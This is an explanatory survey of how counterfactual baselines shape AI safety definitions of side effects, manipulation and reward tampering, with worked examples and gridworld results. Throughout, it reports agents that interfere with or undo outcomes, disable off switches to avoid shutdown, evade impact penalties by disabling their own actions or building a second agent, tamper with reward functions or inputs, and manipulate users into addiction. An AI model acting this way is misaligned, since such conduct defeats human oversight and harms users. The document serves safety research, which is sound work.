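# Choosing the counterfactual baseline when defining tampering and manipulation by AI

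## What a counterfactual baseline is and what it does in a definition

A counterfactual baseline is a reference case to compare with what happened, typically what would have happened if an AI system had done something else or nothing. AI safety researchers use such comparisons to define misconduct. They call a change to a system's surroundings a side effect if the system caused it and its task did not require it. They call it reward tampering when a system influences the process that produces its reward or feedback instead of doing the intended task. Manipulation has no agreed definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the existing definitions by incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The comparison is part of judging harm, which depends on whether the person is worse off than they would otherwise have been. The same conduct can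 count as misconduct under one baseline but not another, so anyone who writes or judges such a definition has to understand the baseline's role in it.

### Basic notions

Most of the formal definitions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical score. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) sets out the usual terms. The agent is the system that acts, and a state is a description of its environment at one moment. At each time step, the agent takes an action according to its policy, a rule for choosing actions in each state, and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The paper also assumes a do-nothing action, the "noop", which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

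Working out what would have happened otherwise requires a causal model. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the kind that Judea Pearl developed, in which a function computes each variable from its direct causes and a chance factor that the model leaves unexplained. In the paper's example, a recommender picks posts, the posts affect a user's opinion, and both the posts and the opinion affect clicks. An intervention, written do(posts = apolitical), replaces the function that picks the posts with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged. Recomputing the opinion with the chance factors held at the same values gives the counterfactual opinion, which is what this user would have thought after apolitical posts.

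### Baseline, deviation measure, and a threshold or weight

Krakovna and colleagues split a side-effects penalty into a baseline state s′ and a deviation measure d, which turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number. At each step the agent then receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

where r is the reward for the task and β sets how much a deviation costs. An agent crossing a room can walk round a vase and lose a second or two, so a modest penalty is enough to save the vase. Nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs, and there the large task reward outweighs the penalty. A flat rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette at any reward.

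The form is older than that paper. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote it as U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R is the impact and μ is the weight. They bounded u but not R, so that no gain in u could justify unlimited impact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, use the same three components and find that they cover most proposals in the literature.

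Other definitions replace the weight with a threshold. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, compare a person's expected preferences under a candidate policy with those under a reference policy, and call the distance at time t the divergence. A policy is admissible only if the divergences over the whole period total no more than a budget B and none exceeds a limit δ. They describe δ as a cap on the speed of change, but as written it caps the size of the divergence at each moment, so a divergence of up to δ can appear overnight. The budget also counts an existing divergence again at each time step. If the divergence grows by one point a week for seven weeks, its largest value is 7, but the weekly values add up to 28.

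### One user, three baselines

Suppose a user's support for a policy is 40 out of 100 when they start using an AI news assistant, and 55 a month later. It would have been 48 with no assistant and 46 with one that picked articles at random. Under the definition, deviation is the difference in points, and any influence above 8 points is excessive.

| Baseline | Support in that case | Measured influence | Above 8? |
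|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 40 | 15 | Yes |
| No assistant | 48 | 7 | No |
| Assistant picking at random | 46 | 9 | Yes |

The literature also calls the starting state a baseline, although it is a record of the past and involves no counterfactual. Comparing with it attributes to the assistant 8 points of change that the user would have gone through anyway. Carroll and colleagues object to this baseline because people change without anyone manipulating them, and many of the changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps someone informed. They describe estimating a person's "natural shifts" and comparing with those instead.

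Changing the limit does not remove the disagreement. With a limit of 6, all three rows would count against the assistant, but the starting-state and no-assistant figures differ by however much the user would have moved alone, which varies from person to person. For a user who would have reached 54 unaided, the two figures would be 15 and 1, which fall on opposite sides of the limit.

If the definition uses a penalty instead of a threshold, the baseline also changes which conduct scores best. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each point of difference from the baseline, and the conduct that takes the user to 55 earns a task reward of 10. The assistant could also leave the user alone, in which case support drifts to 48, or feed the user articles that hold support at 40. Neither of these earns a reward. If the baseline is what happens without the assistant, the three options score 3, 0 and −8. If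 the baseline is the starting state, they score −5, −8 and 0, so the assistant scores best by suppressing 8 points of change it did not cause and worst by leaving the user alone.

### Filtering out other causes, or setting a standard

A baseline can filter out changes that the agent did not cause, or it can set a standard of acceptable conduct.

On the podcast AXRP, Krakovna explained how a baseline can filter out changes that would happen without the agent. In her example, a conveyor belt in a toy restaurant carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. If the outcome is compared with the starting state, the agent is penalized for the empty plate and can lower its penalty by pushing the dish off the belt before the customer gets it. The customer would also eat the sushi if the agent did nothing, so using that world as the baseline removes the penalty for the meal.

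A baseline can also set the standard for judging an agent's behaviour. Lindner and colleagues use it this way when they write that the baseline "should represent a safe policy". In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) draw the line between beneficial and detrimental performance at the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. They note that the side-effects literature uses much the same do-nothing case for a different purpose, to measure impact and constrain behaviour. They also find that a single reference doesn't show how bad detrimental performance is. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the line, but nobody would call that a catastrophe. They therefore add a second reference, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In their toy grid world, the no-agent value is about 7.8 and the unrelated value is 0,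 so an agent that achieves 3.9 has lost people half the value they would have had without it.

People easily confuse a baseline, which describes what happens by default, with a standard for what should happen. A commenter on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, by Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), asked whether the trouble arose because the baseline is sometimes "what should happen" and sometimes the opposite, such as killing a pedestrian. Krakovna replied that the baseline shows what happens by default, and that its role is to keep the agent from being penalized for effects it did not cause. Specifying what should happen usually requires human input about the particular environment, which impact measures try to avoid.

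A baseline that works well as a filter can still be a terrible standard. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably ends in a crash. The comparison with doing nothing is correct as a filter, since the agent does cause the car to stay on the road. Used as a standard, it treats steering as a deviation from the norm of crashing. The news assistant can run into the same problem. Suppose a wave of fabricated stories would have moved the user's support to 48, and an assistant that debunks them leaves it at 39. The assistant caused that 9-point difference, which is above the limit, but the comparison with 48 doesn't show whether it did anything wrong. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this problem in their own framework. They say a no-intervention baseline suits the limiting of manipulation but is insufficient where a person's existing preferences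 encode harm, as with addiction or discrimination.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the reference. If a tutor would have raised a student's interest in mathematics from 40 to 70, and a teaching program does the same, the divergence is zero. That is a reasonable measure of whether the program behaved acceptably, but it is useless as an estimate of the program's effect on the student, which may be the full 30 points. Marklund and colleagues make a related complaint about a definition of reward hacking by Cassidy Laidlaw and co-authors, which leaves the choice of reference policy open. If that policy is good, an agent can fall short of it without doing any damage.

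*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) explains much of why one baseline so often serves as both filter and standard. It points out that a starting-state baseline assumes the environment already suits the designer's purposes, while an inaction baseline assumes that the processes already under way do. When the assumption holds, what happens by default is also roughly acceptable, so the filter can pass for a standard. The assumption fails in the highway and fabricated stories examples.

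### Choices that fix the baseline

"What would have happened otherwise" refers to a definite case only once someone has decided what to vary, from what moment, what to replace it with and what to hold fixed.

A counterfactual can vary a single action, the AI's whole policy or the deployment itself. The choice matters because small effects add up. If seventy recommendations each moved the user by a tenth of a point, each would pass a test of single actions, even though the deployment moved the user by 7 points. Varying the policy and varying the deployment also give different answers because, as Lindner and colleagues note, an agent's presence can influence the environment even if it never acts. For instance, a user with a silent assistant on their phone might stop visiting news sites. Armstrong and Levinstein chose to vary the deployment, and imagined an activation signal that passes through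 an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Even a world where the signal is blocked is not quite a world without the AI, because its builders would notice the failure and probably try again. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest sealing the AI in a box, so that outsiders cannot see whether it is running and any visible impact comes from its decisions alone.

A counterfactual also needs a starting moment. A simulated episode has a first step, but a human life has no obvious equivalent, and the choice of moment changes the baseline. A driver who "does nothing" from breakfast onwards never takes the car out of the garage, while one who does nothing from the middle of the motorway leaves a moving car uncontrolled. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark that tests the safety of AI agents that use software tools, fixes the moment explicitly. Its counterfactual branches share the same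 history and environment snapshot up to a chosen decision point, and differ only in the intervention applied from then on.

*BLINDSPOT* also shows how many actions could serve as the baseline. It lists nine interventions, including warning the user, asking for approval, restoring an earlier state and refusing outright. Doing nothing is only one candidate, and Krakovna told AXRP that it is not well defined outside toy environments. Marklund and colleagues point out that random actions barely change some environments and wreck others, so a random baseline may be harmless or disastrous depending on the environment. Experiments on people need a concrete alternative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, reports the effects of conversations with an AI model relative to those of flip cards.

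The remaining choice is how the baseline treats chance events. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a scandal that helps the measure breaks during the month. Without the assistant, the user would end at 52 if it breaks and at 44 if it doesn't, which averages to the 48 in the table. If the scandal breaks and the user ends at 55, the assistant's influence is 7 points measured against the average but only 3 measured against the 52. If the scandal doesn't break and the user still ends at 55, the influence measured against the 44 is 11 points, which is over the limit.

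Krakovna, again on AXRP, argues for matching with the example of a customer who has a 10 per cent chance of walking in and eating the sushi. If the customer was coming, the agent should not take the dish away, and if not, the agent should not destroy it. An average over the two cases cannot express both requirements. Armstrong and Levinstein argue against matching with the example of an AI that tips a very close election by serving a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits that morning. Any small change could have done the same, they argue, so the effect should not count as high impact, and they look instead at what could have been predicted beforehand. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a simulated environment with chaotic dynamics, compares the whole distribution of do-nothing outcomes with the distribution that follows the agent's actions, whereas Kanwal and Tran compare expected values.

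Matching is also difficult in practice. Krakovna's solution is to replay the simulation with the same random seed, the number that fixes all its chance events, but she doubts this would work in the real world. Nobody can rerun a user's month with the same news but without the assistant, so a figure like 48 would have to be an estimate, most likely an average over similar people.

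## Choosing a baseline for side effects

Work on side effects has mostly used three baselines: the starting state, inaction (the agent does nothing from the start) and stepwise inaction (the agent skips only its latest action). Researchers compared them in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, where a program can compute exactly what would have happened without the agent. Any bad behaviour therefore comes from the definition, not from an error in estimating the counterfactual.

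### What each baseline encourages

The starting-state baseline encourages interference, which means stopping changes that the agent did not cause. This is why the agent in the sushi restaurant takes the dish away from the customer. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) mention the moving hands of a clock, which also count as a departure from the starting state. The starting state works well as a baseline if the agent is the only source of change in its world.

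The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the clock would have ticked and the customer would have eaten anyway. But it encourages offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work. Krakovna and colleagues built a small test environment to show this. A vase rides on a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. Because the vase would break if the agent did nothing, an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline. Suppose the agent loses 2 points for each step this deviation lasts, and 15 of the episode's 20 steps remain after the rescue. If the agent leaves the vase on the floor, it finishes with 50 − 30 = 20 points, but if it puts the vase back on the belt, the world soon matches the baseline again and the agent keeps most of the 50.

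Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to stop this. At each step, it compares the agent's action with doing nothing at that step, given everything the agent has done so far. The agent receives a penalty once, when it takes the vase off the belt and earns the reward. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe on the floor, so the agent receives no penalty for leaving it there and would receive one for putting it back.

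In its simplest form, this baseline misses delayed effects. Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. The vase is still whole just after the drop. By the time it hits the ground, the agent has since taken another action, and doing nothing instead of that action would not have saved the vase, so the baseline now includes the broken vase.

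The outcome of doing nothing can also be so bad that using it as the baseline hides other damage. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a winding road could spill coffee in the car without a penalty, because if it did nothing the car would crash and the coffee would spill anyway.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility

The two best-known deviation measures look at what the agent could still do from each state. Krakovna and colleagues start from the reachability of a state y from a state x:

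R(x; y) = max_π E[γ_r^N_π(x; y)]

Here N_π(x; y) is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ_r = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

The simplest measure built on this is unreachability, 1 − R(s_t; s′_t), where s_t is the actual state and s′_t the baseline state. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent can't get back to the baseline, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging the losses over the set S of all states:

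d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

The baseline enters this formula only through s′_t, which can come from any of the three rules. The rest is the deviation measure.

Suppose an agent can move between two rooms and there are two vases, each either whole or broken. That makes eight states, all reachable while both vases are whole. With no discounting (γ_r = 1), breaking one vase puts four of the eight states out of reach, for a deviation of 0.5. Breaking both puts six out of reach, for a deviation of 0.75. Unreachability would be 1 in both cases.

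Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces the list of states with a list of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most discounted reward that the agent could expect under goal i if it took action a in state s, and let ∅ be the do-nothing action. Then

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

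where R is the task reward and λ the weight. SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The comparison with ∅ is the baseline, here stepwise inaction, and the sum of absolute differences is the deviation measure.

The scaling gives λ a definite meaning in their experiments. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can pursue no auxiliary goal, so the penalty equals the scale. A goal worth 1 therefore yields 1 − λ, which is 0.33 at their default λ of 0.67. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes the task.

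Relative reachability penalizes only losses, whereas attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains, in order to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to someone switching the agent off, then avoiding the switch increases what the agent can achieve, and a measure that counts only losses would not penalize it. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalizing gains can also hinder desirable change.

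Neither measure distinguishes good changes from bad ones unless someone builds that distinction into the goals or weights. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the general problem with the example of a chemical plant. A penalty on the mass of the plant's waste may favor a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen.

### Inaction rollouts

To catch delayed effects, the stepwise baseline needs a forecast. An inaction rollout is the sequence of states that follows if the agent does nothing from some moment onwards. The method runs one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state, then compares them. Krakovna and colleagues give each rollout the value

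RV_x(s_t) = (1 − γ) Σ_{k≥0} γ^k V_x(s_{t+k})

where s_{t+k} is the state after k further steps of doing nothing, and V_x is the value of that state by one standard x, such as the reachability of a particular state or the reward attainable under a particular goal. The deviation measure then compares the rollout values instead of the immediate ones.

Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Let V be 1 while the agent could still save the vase and 0 afterwards, and let the discount factor γ be 0.9. The rollout from the actual state has a value of 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The rollout from the baseline has a value of 1, because the vase never goes on the belt. The difference is 0.81, whereas comparing the two states immediately gives 0.

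The tower example is less clear for these measures. If nobody can catch the vase, every state with a whole vase becomes unreachable as soon as it is dropped, so relative reachability counts the loss without a rollout. The rollout matters most when the agent could still prevent the damage.

Turner and colleagues show how much a rollout can change the penalty. In their example, the episode ends in shutdown unless the agent disables an off switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. Compared with doing nothing for one step, disabling the switch immediately carries a penalty of only 1, because the agent could still disable it at the next step. Compared with shutdown, it carries a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in their experiments.

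Turner and colleagues compare rollouts at a single future time step, which is simple but misses anything that happens later, while the infinite sum covers all later steps. Both versions assume that the agent takes one action and then stops. Lindner and colleagues object that this misjudges any action that needs a follow-up, since an agent that jumps, for example, can't plan its landing. They suggest that the forecast from the agent's action should instead assume that the agent continues with its current policy.

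### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. Their agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate value estimate for each action in each state, and trained for 10,000 episodes. The researchers scored the agents with a performance function that the agents could not observe, where 1 meant desired behaviour and 0 undesired behaviour, and averaged the scores over 20 random seeds. For each penalty, they tried values of the weight β between 0.1 and 300 and chose the one that gave the best performance. The results therefore show how well each penalty can perform when well tuned, and a designer without access to the true score could not count on doing as well.

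In the sushi world, relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with the other two baselines. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Unreachability passed with the starting-state baseline only because the agent couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and didn't affect the agent's behaviour.

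In the vase world, discounted relative reachability scored 0 with the inaction baseline because the agent took the vase off the belt and put it back. Every measure did well with the stepwise baseline. A third world contained a box that the agent had to push out of its way, either to the side or into a corner from which nobody could recover it. Unreachability failed there with all three baselines, and the other two measures passed with all three.

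Krakovna and colleagues attribute offsetting to the baseline, but in their own results, undiscounted relative reachability did not produce offsetting even with the inaction baseline. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so this measure does not penalize it and the agent has nothing to offset. A designer can thus avoid the problem without changing the baseline, but only by ignoring every reversible side effect.

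Turner and colleagues tested agents in five worlds, each with a different side effect to avoid: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. They drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random for each trial and changed one design choice at a time. The agents in the table planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world.

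| Version of attainable utility preservation | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Stepwise inaction, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

A version that learned without a model, and so had no rollouts, failed the off-switch test. The random goals worked surprisingly well, with as few as five being enough in the crate world. This suggests that keeping many arbitrary goals within reach tends to keep the right one within reach too. But these are tiny worlds, each built to expose one known fault, so passing all five tests is little evidence that the method avoids faults nobody had thought of yet.

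### The door and the red light

Vika described one such fault in July 2020, when she called stepwise inaction the baseline that people then considered best. In her first example, an agent must open the front door to go to the store. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) adds a vase indoors, which the wind will knock over if the door stays open.

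Suppose a broken vase carries a 10-point penalty. When the agent opens the door, the stepwise method compares two rollouts. In one, the agent opens the door and then does nothing, and the wind breaks the vase. In the other, the agent does nothing at all, so the door stays shut and the vase survives. The agent therefore receives the 10-point penalty for opening the door.

The agent is now outside, with the door open and the vase still whole. The new baseline is doing nothing from here, which lets the vase break. If the agent walks away, the vase breaks just as it does in the baseline, so the agent incurs no further penalty. If it closes the door, it saves the vase but doesn't recover the 10 points. A measure that counts gains as well as losses even penalizes it a second time, because a whole vase now differs from the baseline.

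| What the agent does | Stepwise, on opening the door | Stepwise, afterwards | Inaction, comparing final states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the door open | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Closes the door, counting only losses | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Closes the door, counting gains too | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Closing the door also takes an extra step, so an agent using the stepwise baseline leaves it open. The inaction baseline still compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never left the house and the vase is whole, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

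The red-light example works the same way, but the harm is greater. An agent has to drive along a straight road from A to B and gets its reward when it reaches B. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps a constant speed if the agent does nothing. Further along there is a red light and a pedestrian crossing the road.

When the agent accelerates, the rollout shows the car running the light and hitting the pedestrian, whereas in the baseline the car stays parked. The agent receives the full penalty for the collision at this point, whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default, so driving on incurs no further penalty, while braking would probably incur one for departing from the default. The stepwise baseline therefore gives the agent a reason to run the light. The inaction baseline still compares with the parked car, so the agent has a reason to stop, wait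 and then accelerate again.

The rollout predicts the harm correctly in both examples. But the agent receives the penalty for that harm when it sets the harm in motion, and preventing the harm afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty. If the task requires that first action, the penalty can't change what the agent does next.

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both examples of offsetting. The inaction baseline gives the agent an incentive to do both, and the stepwise baseline removes that incentive. Vika distinguishes the two cases by whether the effect being offset is part of the task. Keeping the vase whole is the purpose of the rescue, while opening the door is only a means of getting to the store. None of the three baselines specifies which effects are part of the task.

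### Repairing the inaction baseline

Vika proposes returning to the inaction baseline and putting the missing information in the task reward. The designer would reward every state in which the task remains done, instead of only the moment of completion. In the belt world, the agent would get 1 point for each step on which the vase is whole, so it would lose points by putting the vase back on the belt.

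This requires the designer to identify which lasting effects belong to the task, which she considers reasonable because it is part of describing what the agent should do. The reward for those effects also has to outweigh the penalty for deviating from the baseline. If a whole vase earns 1 point a step but incurs a penalty of 2 points a step as a deviation, the agent still does better by letting it break.

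If such a reward isn't feasible, she suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. On the belt, the agent receives the reward when it removes the vase, so the new baseline contains a whole vase and the agent has nothing to offset. On the trip to the store, the agent receives no reward until the end, so the baseline is still the house with its door closed, and the agent has a reason to close the door. The reward must be sparse, without the small intermediate rewards that designers often add to speed up learning. A reward for stepping outside, for example, would restart the baseline with the door open and remove the reason to close it. The method also needs inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end, to catch effects still under way.

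The inaction baseline also creates a technical problem. Standard reinforcement learning assumes the Markov property, meaning that the reward depends on the current state and not on the path to it. The stepwise baseline needs only the previous state, but the inaction baseline also depends on how many steps have passed since the start. Vika suggests using one state drawn at random from the do-nothing sequence as the baseline, or computing a single penalty at the start by comparing a rollout of the agent's whole policy with a rollout of doing nothing.

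Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to the state-based reward. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent pursue the finished state regardless of its side effects. Second, many tasks have no finished state and earn reward along the way. Third, an agent that keeps collecting reward after completing its task has a new reason to avoid shutdown. They propose using a causal graph instead, so that the agent would leave alone whatever the completed goal causes but could undo other effects. This would distinguish the vase case from the door case, but it requires a causal graph of the environment and still requires a task with a definite goal.

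*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) instead considers how long ago an effect occurred. Undoing a recent effect is often desirable, as with the door, and does little damage even when it isn't. Undoing an old one is riskier because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. The paper suggests that the agent could choose a whole policy for a limited period and compare it with doing nothing over that period. This would let the agent close the door behind it without encouraging it to reverse last year's work. But it wouldn't protect the vase on the belt if the whole rescue happened within the period.

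### An agent that restricts itself

Stuart Armstrong, commenting under Vika's post, argued that the stepwise penalty is also time-inconsistent, meaning that an agent would give up some reward now to restrict what it can do later.

A small version of his example shows how this happens. A robot has to reach a blue button. The penalty uses one auxiliary goal, reaching a red button worth 1 point, with a discount factor of 0.9. The robot starts 10 steps from the red button, where that goal is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Its direct route to the blue button passes within 2 steps of the red one, where the goal is worth 0.81, and then leads away until the robot is 10 steps from the red button again. The goal's value rises by about 0.46 and then falls by the same amount, so the stepwise penalties add up to about 0.92. If reaching the blue button is worth 1 point, the robot is left with about 0.08.

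Now suppose the robot can disable its own ability to move south for a very long time, and that it can reach the red button only from the north. Disabling this ability drops the value of the red-button goal from 0.35 to almost nothing, so the robot incurs a one-time penalty of 0.35. It can then walk straight to the blue button without further penalties and finish with 0.65. The robot accepts this penalty to remove an action it was never going to take, because the penalty depends on what it could have done.

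Armstrong originally argued against the stepwise baseline, and the text still opens that way, although its title now names the inaction and initial-state baselines instead. The argument applies to all three. Under the inaction and initial-state baselines, the reference robot stays 10 steps from the red button, so the real robot would make sacrifices to ensure that it couldn't reach the button in fewer than 10 steps.

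In a follow-up, Armstrong traced the problem to the deviation measure. Both relative reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent could achieve with its best available policy, so the result depends on which actions the agent has. If the measure compared only features of the two states, such as the number of whole vases, disabling an action would not change the penalty. The argument is therefore a reason to distrust measures based on the agent's options, but it doesn't favour one baseline over another.

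Such measures have another loophole. Naiff and Goel report that an agent can sometimes avoid a penalty on gaining power by building a second agent, because the measure tracks only what the first agent can do.

### The future-task method

The future-task method, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in their 2020 paper, begins with the reason side effects matter: someone may want the agent to do something else in the same environment later. It therefore adds a reward for remaining able to do possible future tasks:

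r_aux(s_T) = β · D(s_T) · Σ_i F(i) · V_i(s_T)

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and each task is to reach a goal state. V_i(s_T) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps to that goal. D is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise. β sets the importance of the future.

This version has no baseline, and it leads the agent to interfere. If the customer eats the sushi, every future task involving the sushi becomes impossible, so the agent takes the sushi away. The paper gives a minimal example with two states, where the default action leads irreversibly from state 0 to state 1. The agent has an incentive to resist this change whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1), where F is the probability of each state's task. If both tasks are equally likely and γ is 0.99, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.005, so the agent resists.

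The full method adds a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, which runs from the beginning of the episode for as many steps as the agent has taken. An imaginary reference agent starts each future task from the state that the baseline policy reached, while the real agent starts from its own. The reward for the task arrives only when both have reached the goal:

V_i(s_T, s′_T) = E[γ^max(N_i(s_T), N_i(s′_T))]

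If the real agent needs 3 steps to reach a goal and the reference agent needs 5, the value is γ⁵, so the real agent gets no benefit from being better placed than the default. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the reference agent can never reach a goal that involves it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

Krakovna and colleagues also define an interference incentive formally. It exists if some policy earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy when the task reward is zero. They prove that a deterministic world has no such incentive. The larger of N_i(s_T) and N_i(s′_T) is never less than N_i(s′_T), so no policy can earn more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy. The proof does not extend to worlds with chance events, where the comparison would have to use the same chance events in both cases.

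In the experiments, the exact version interfered with the sushi once per episode without a baseline and never with one. In a version that used a neural network to approximate the values, the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode, but this version was less reliable than the exact one at avoiding side effects. In the largest world, which contained three boxes and three coins, the exact version ran out of memory. The approximate version caused about one side effect per episode there with or without the baseline, compared with three for an agent that had no auxiliary reward.

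In a deterministic world, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline. It handles the door correctly because the baseline runs from the start, but it can encourage the agent to put the rescued vase back. For that case, the paper relies on the same state-based task reward as Krakovna's post.

### What recent work uses

The trade-off between delayed effects and offsetting still appears unresolved. Lindner and colleagues called for a new baseline in 2021, but work from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses the older ones. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise inaction baseline because, as Turner and colleagues argued, it penalizes the agent only once for each action and never for inaction. The paper's penalty applies only to negative changes. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating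 Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of attainable utility preservation but use scores from several overseers, and compare each action with a default such as doing nothing or deferring.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a way to build an AI that accepts correction and shutdown. One component is a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that are uncertain about the state of the world. Its single-step version replaces the usual inaction baseline with a "symbolic inaction" that leaves the world exactly as it is. Ordinary inaction would let sushi on a conveyor belt keep moving, but symbolic inaction freezes it. The baseline is therefore the current state, and in a changing world it would count other people's actions during that step against the agent.

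In a comment on Vika's post, Alex Turner warned that comparing with the current state gives an agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. Nayebi's design ranks deferring to humans and preserving the off switch above the impact penalty. This ranking guards against that incentive in the single-step case.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the more basic objection that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. It proposes giving priority to a constraint on harm to the recipient of the agent's care. Turner conceded much the same limitation in 2020, noting that a vase that breaks on the other side of the planet would never show up in the agent's calculations.

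*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a benchmark for office assistants that uses no counterfactual baseline. The benchmark specifies which changes to emails, calendars and support tickets the user has authorized, and counts any other change as collateral damage. Across 201 tasks and 11 language models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorized change. The figure was 38.8% for ambiguous requests, where the correct behavior was to ask before acting.

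A list of permissions avoids interference and offsetting, since nobody has to work out what would have happened otherwise. But someone has to write the list for every task, and it measures compliance instead of harm. If the user authorizes an assistant to open the door, the vase that breaks as a result doesn't count as a side effect.

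## Choosing a baseline for reward tampering

Tampering and good work can both earn an agent a high reward, so detecting tampering requires comparing the feedback the agent received with the feedback an untouched process would have given. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world where this comparison is exact. The simulator stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push like any other object. If the supervisor's program sets the distance to 3 and the agent reads 40, the feedback is off by 37.

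They write the feedback that the agent observes as

c(s_{t+1}, k_t, δ(s_t, k_t))

Here k_t is the agent's query, such as an action it wants the supervisor to rate, and δ is the feedback the supervisor gives in state s_t. The corruption function c depends on the state of the world when the feedback arrives. If nothing interferes, c returns δ unchanged, so δ is the baseline.

A difference between the two doesn't show why the feedback changed. For example, an agent can knock a block over while exploring. Kumar and colleagues know of no principled way to separate active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback mechanism working. They recommend also comparing the agent's corruption and task performance with those of another agent design.

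### Functions, inputs and people

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. The reward function is typically a program that converts information about the world into a number. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. A self-driving car would instead tamper with the inputs if it exploited a GPS fault to appear to be at its destination, since the reward function would still work correctly but on false information.

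When people's feedback trains the reward function, the agent can also influence those people. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering with the reward function. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that gets its user addicted to games because the user's preferences then become easier to predict and satisfy.

The baseline is hardest to set for people, because nobody has a record of the preferences a user would otherwise have had. A designer can keep a copy of the original program and check the GPS against another sensor. Kumar and colleagues use the user's idealized preferences before any manipulation as the baseline. If that means the preferences on the first day, everything the user later learns from the assistant counts as corruption. If it means whatever preferences form without manipulation, the definition of tampering depends on a definition of manipulation.

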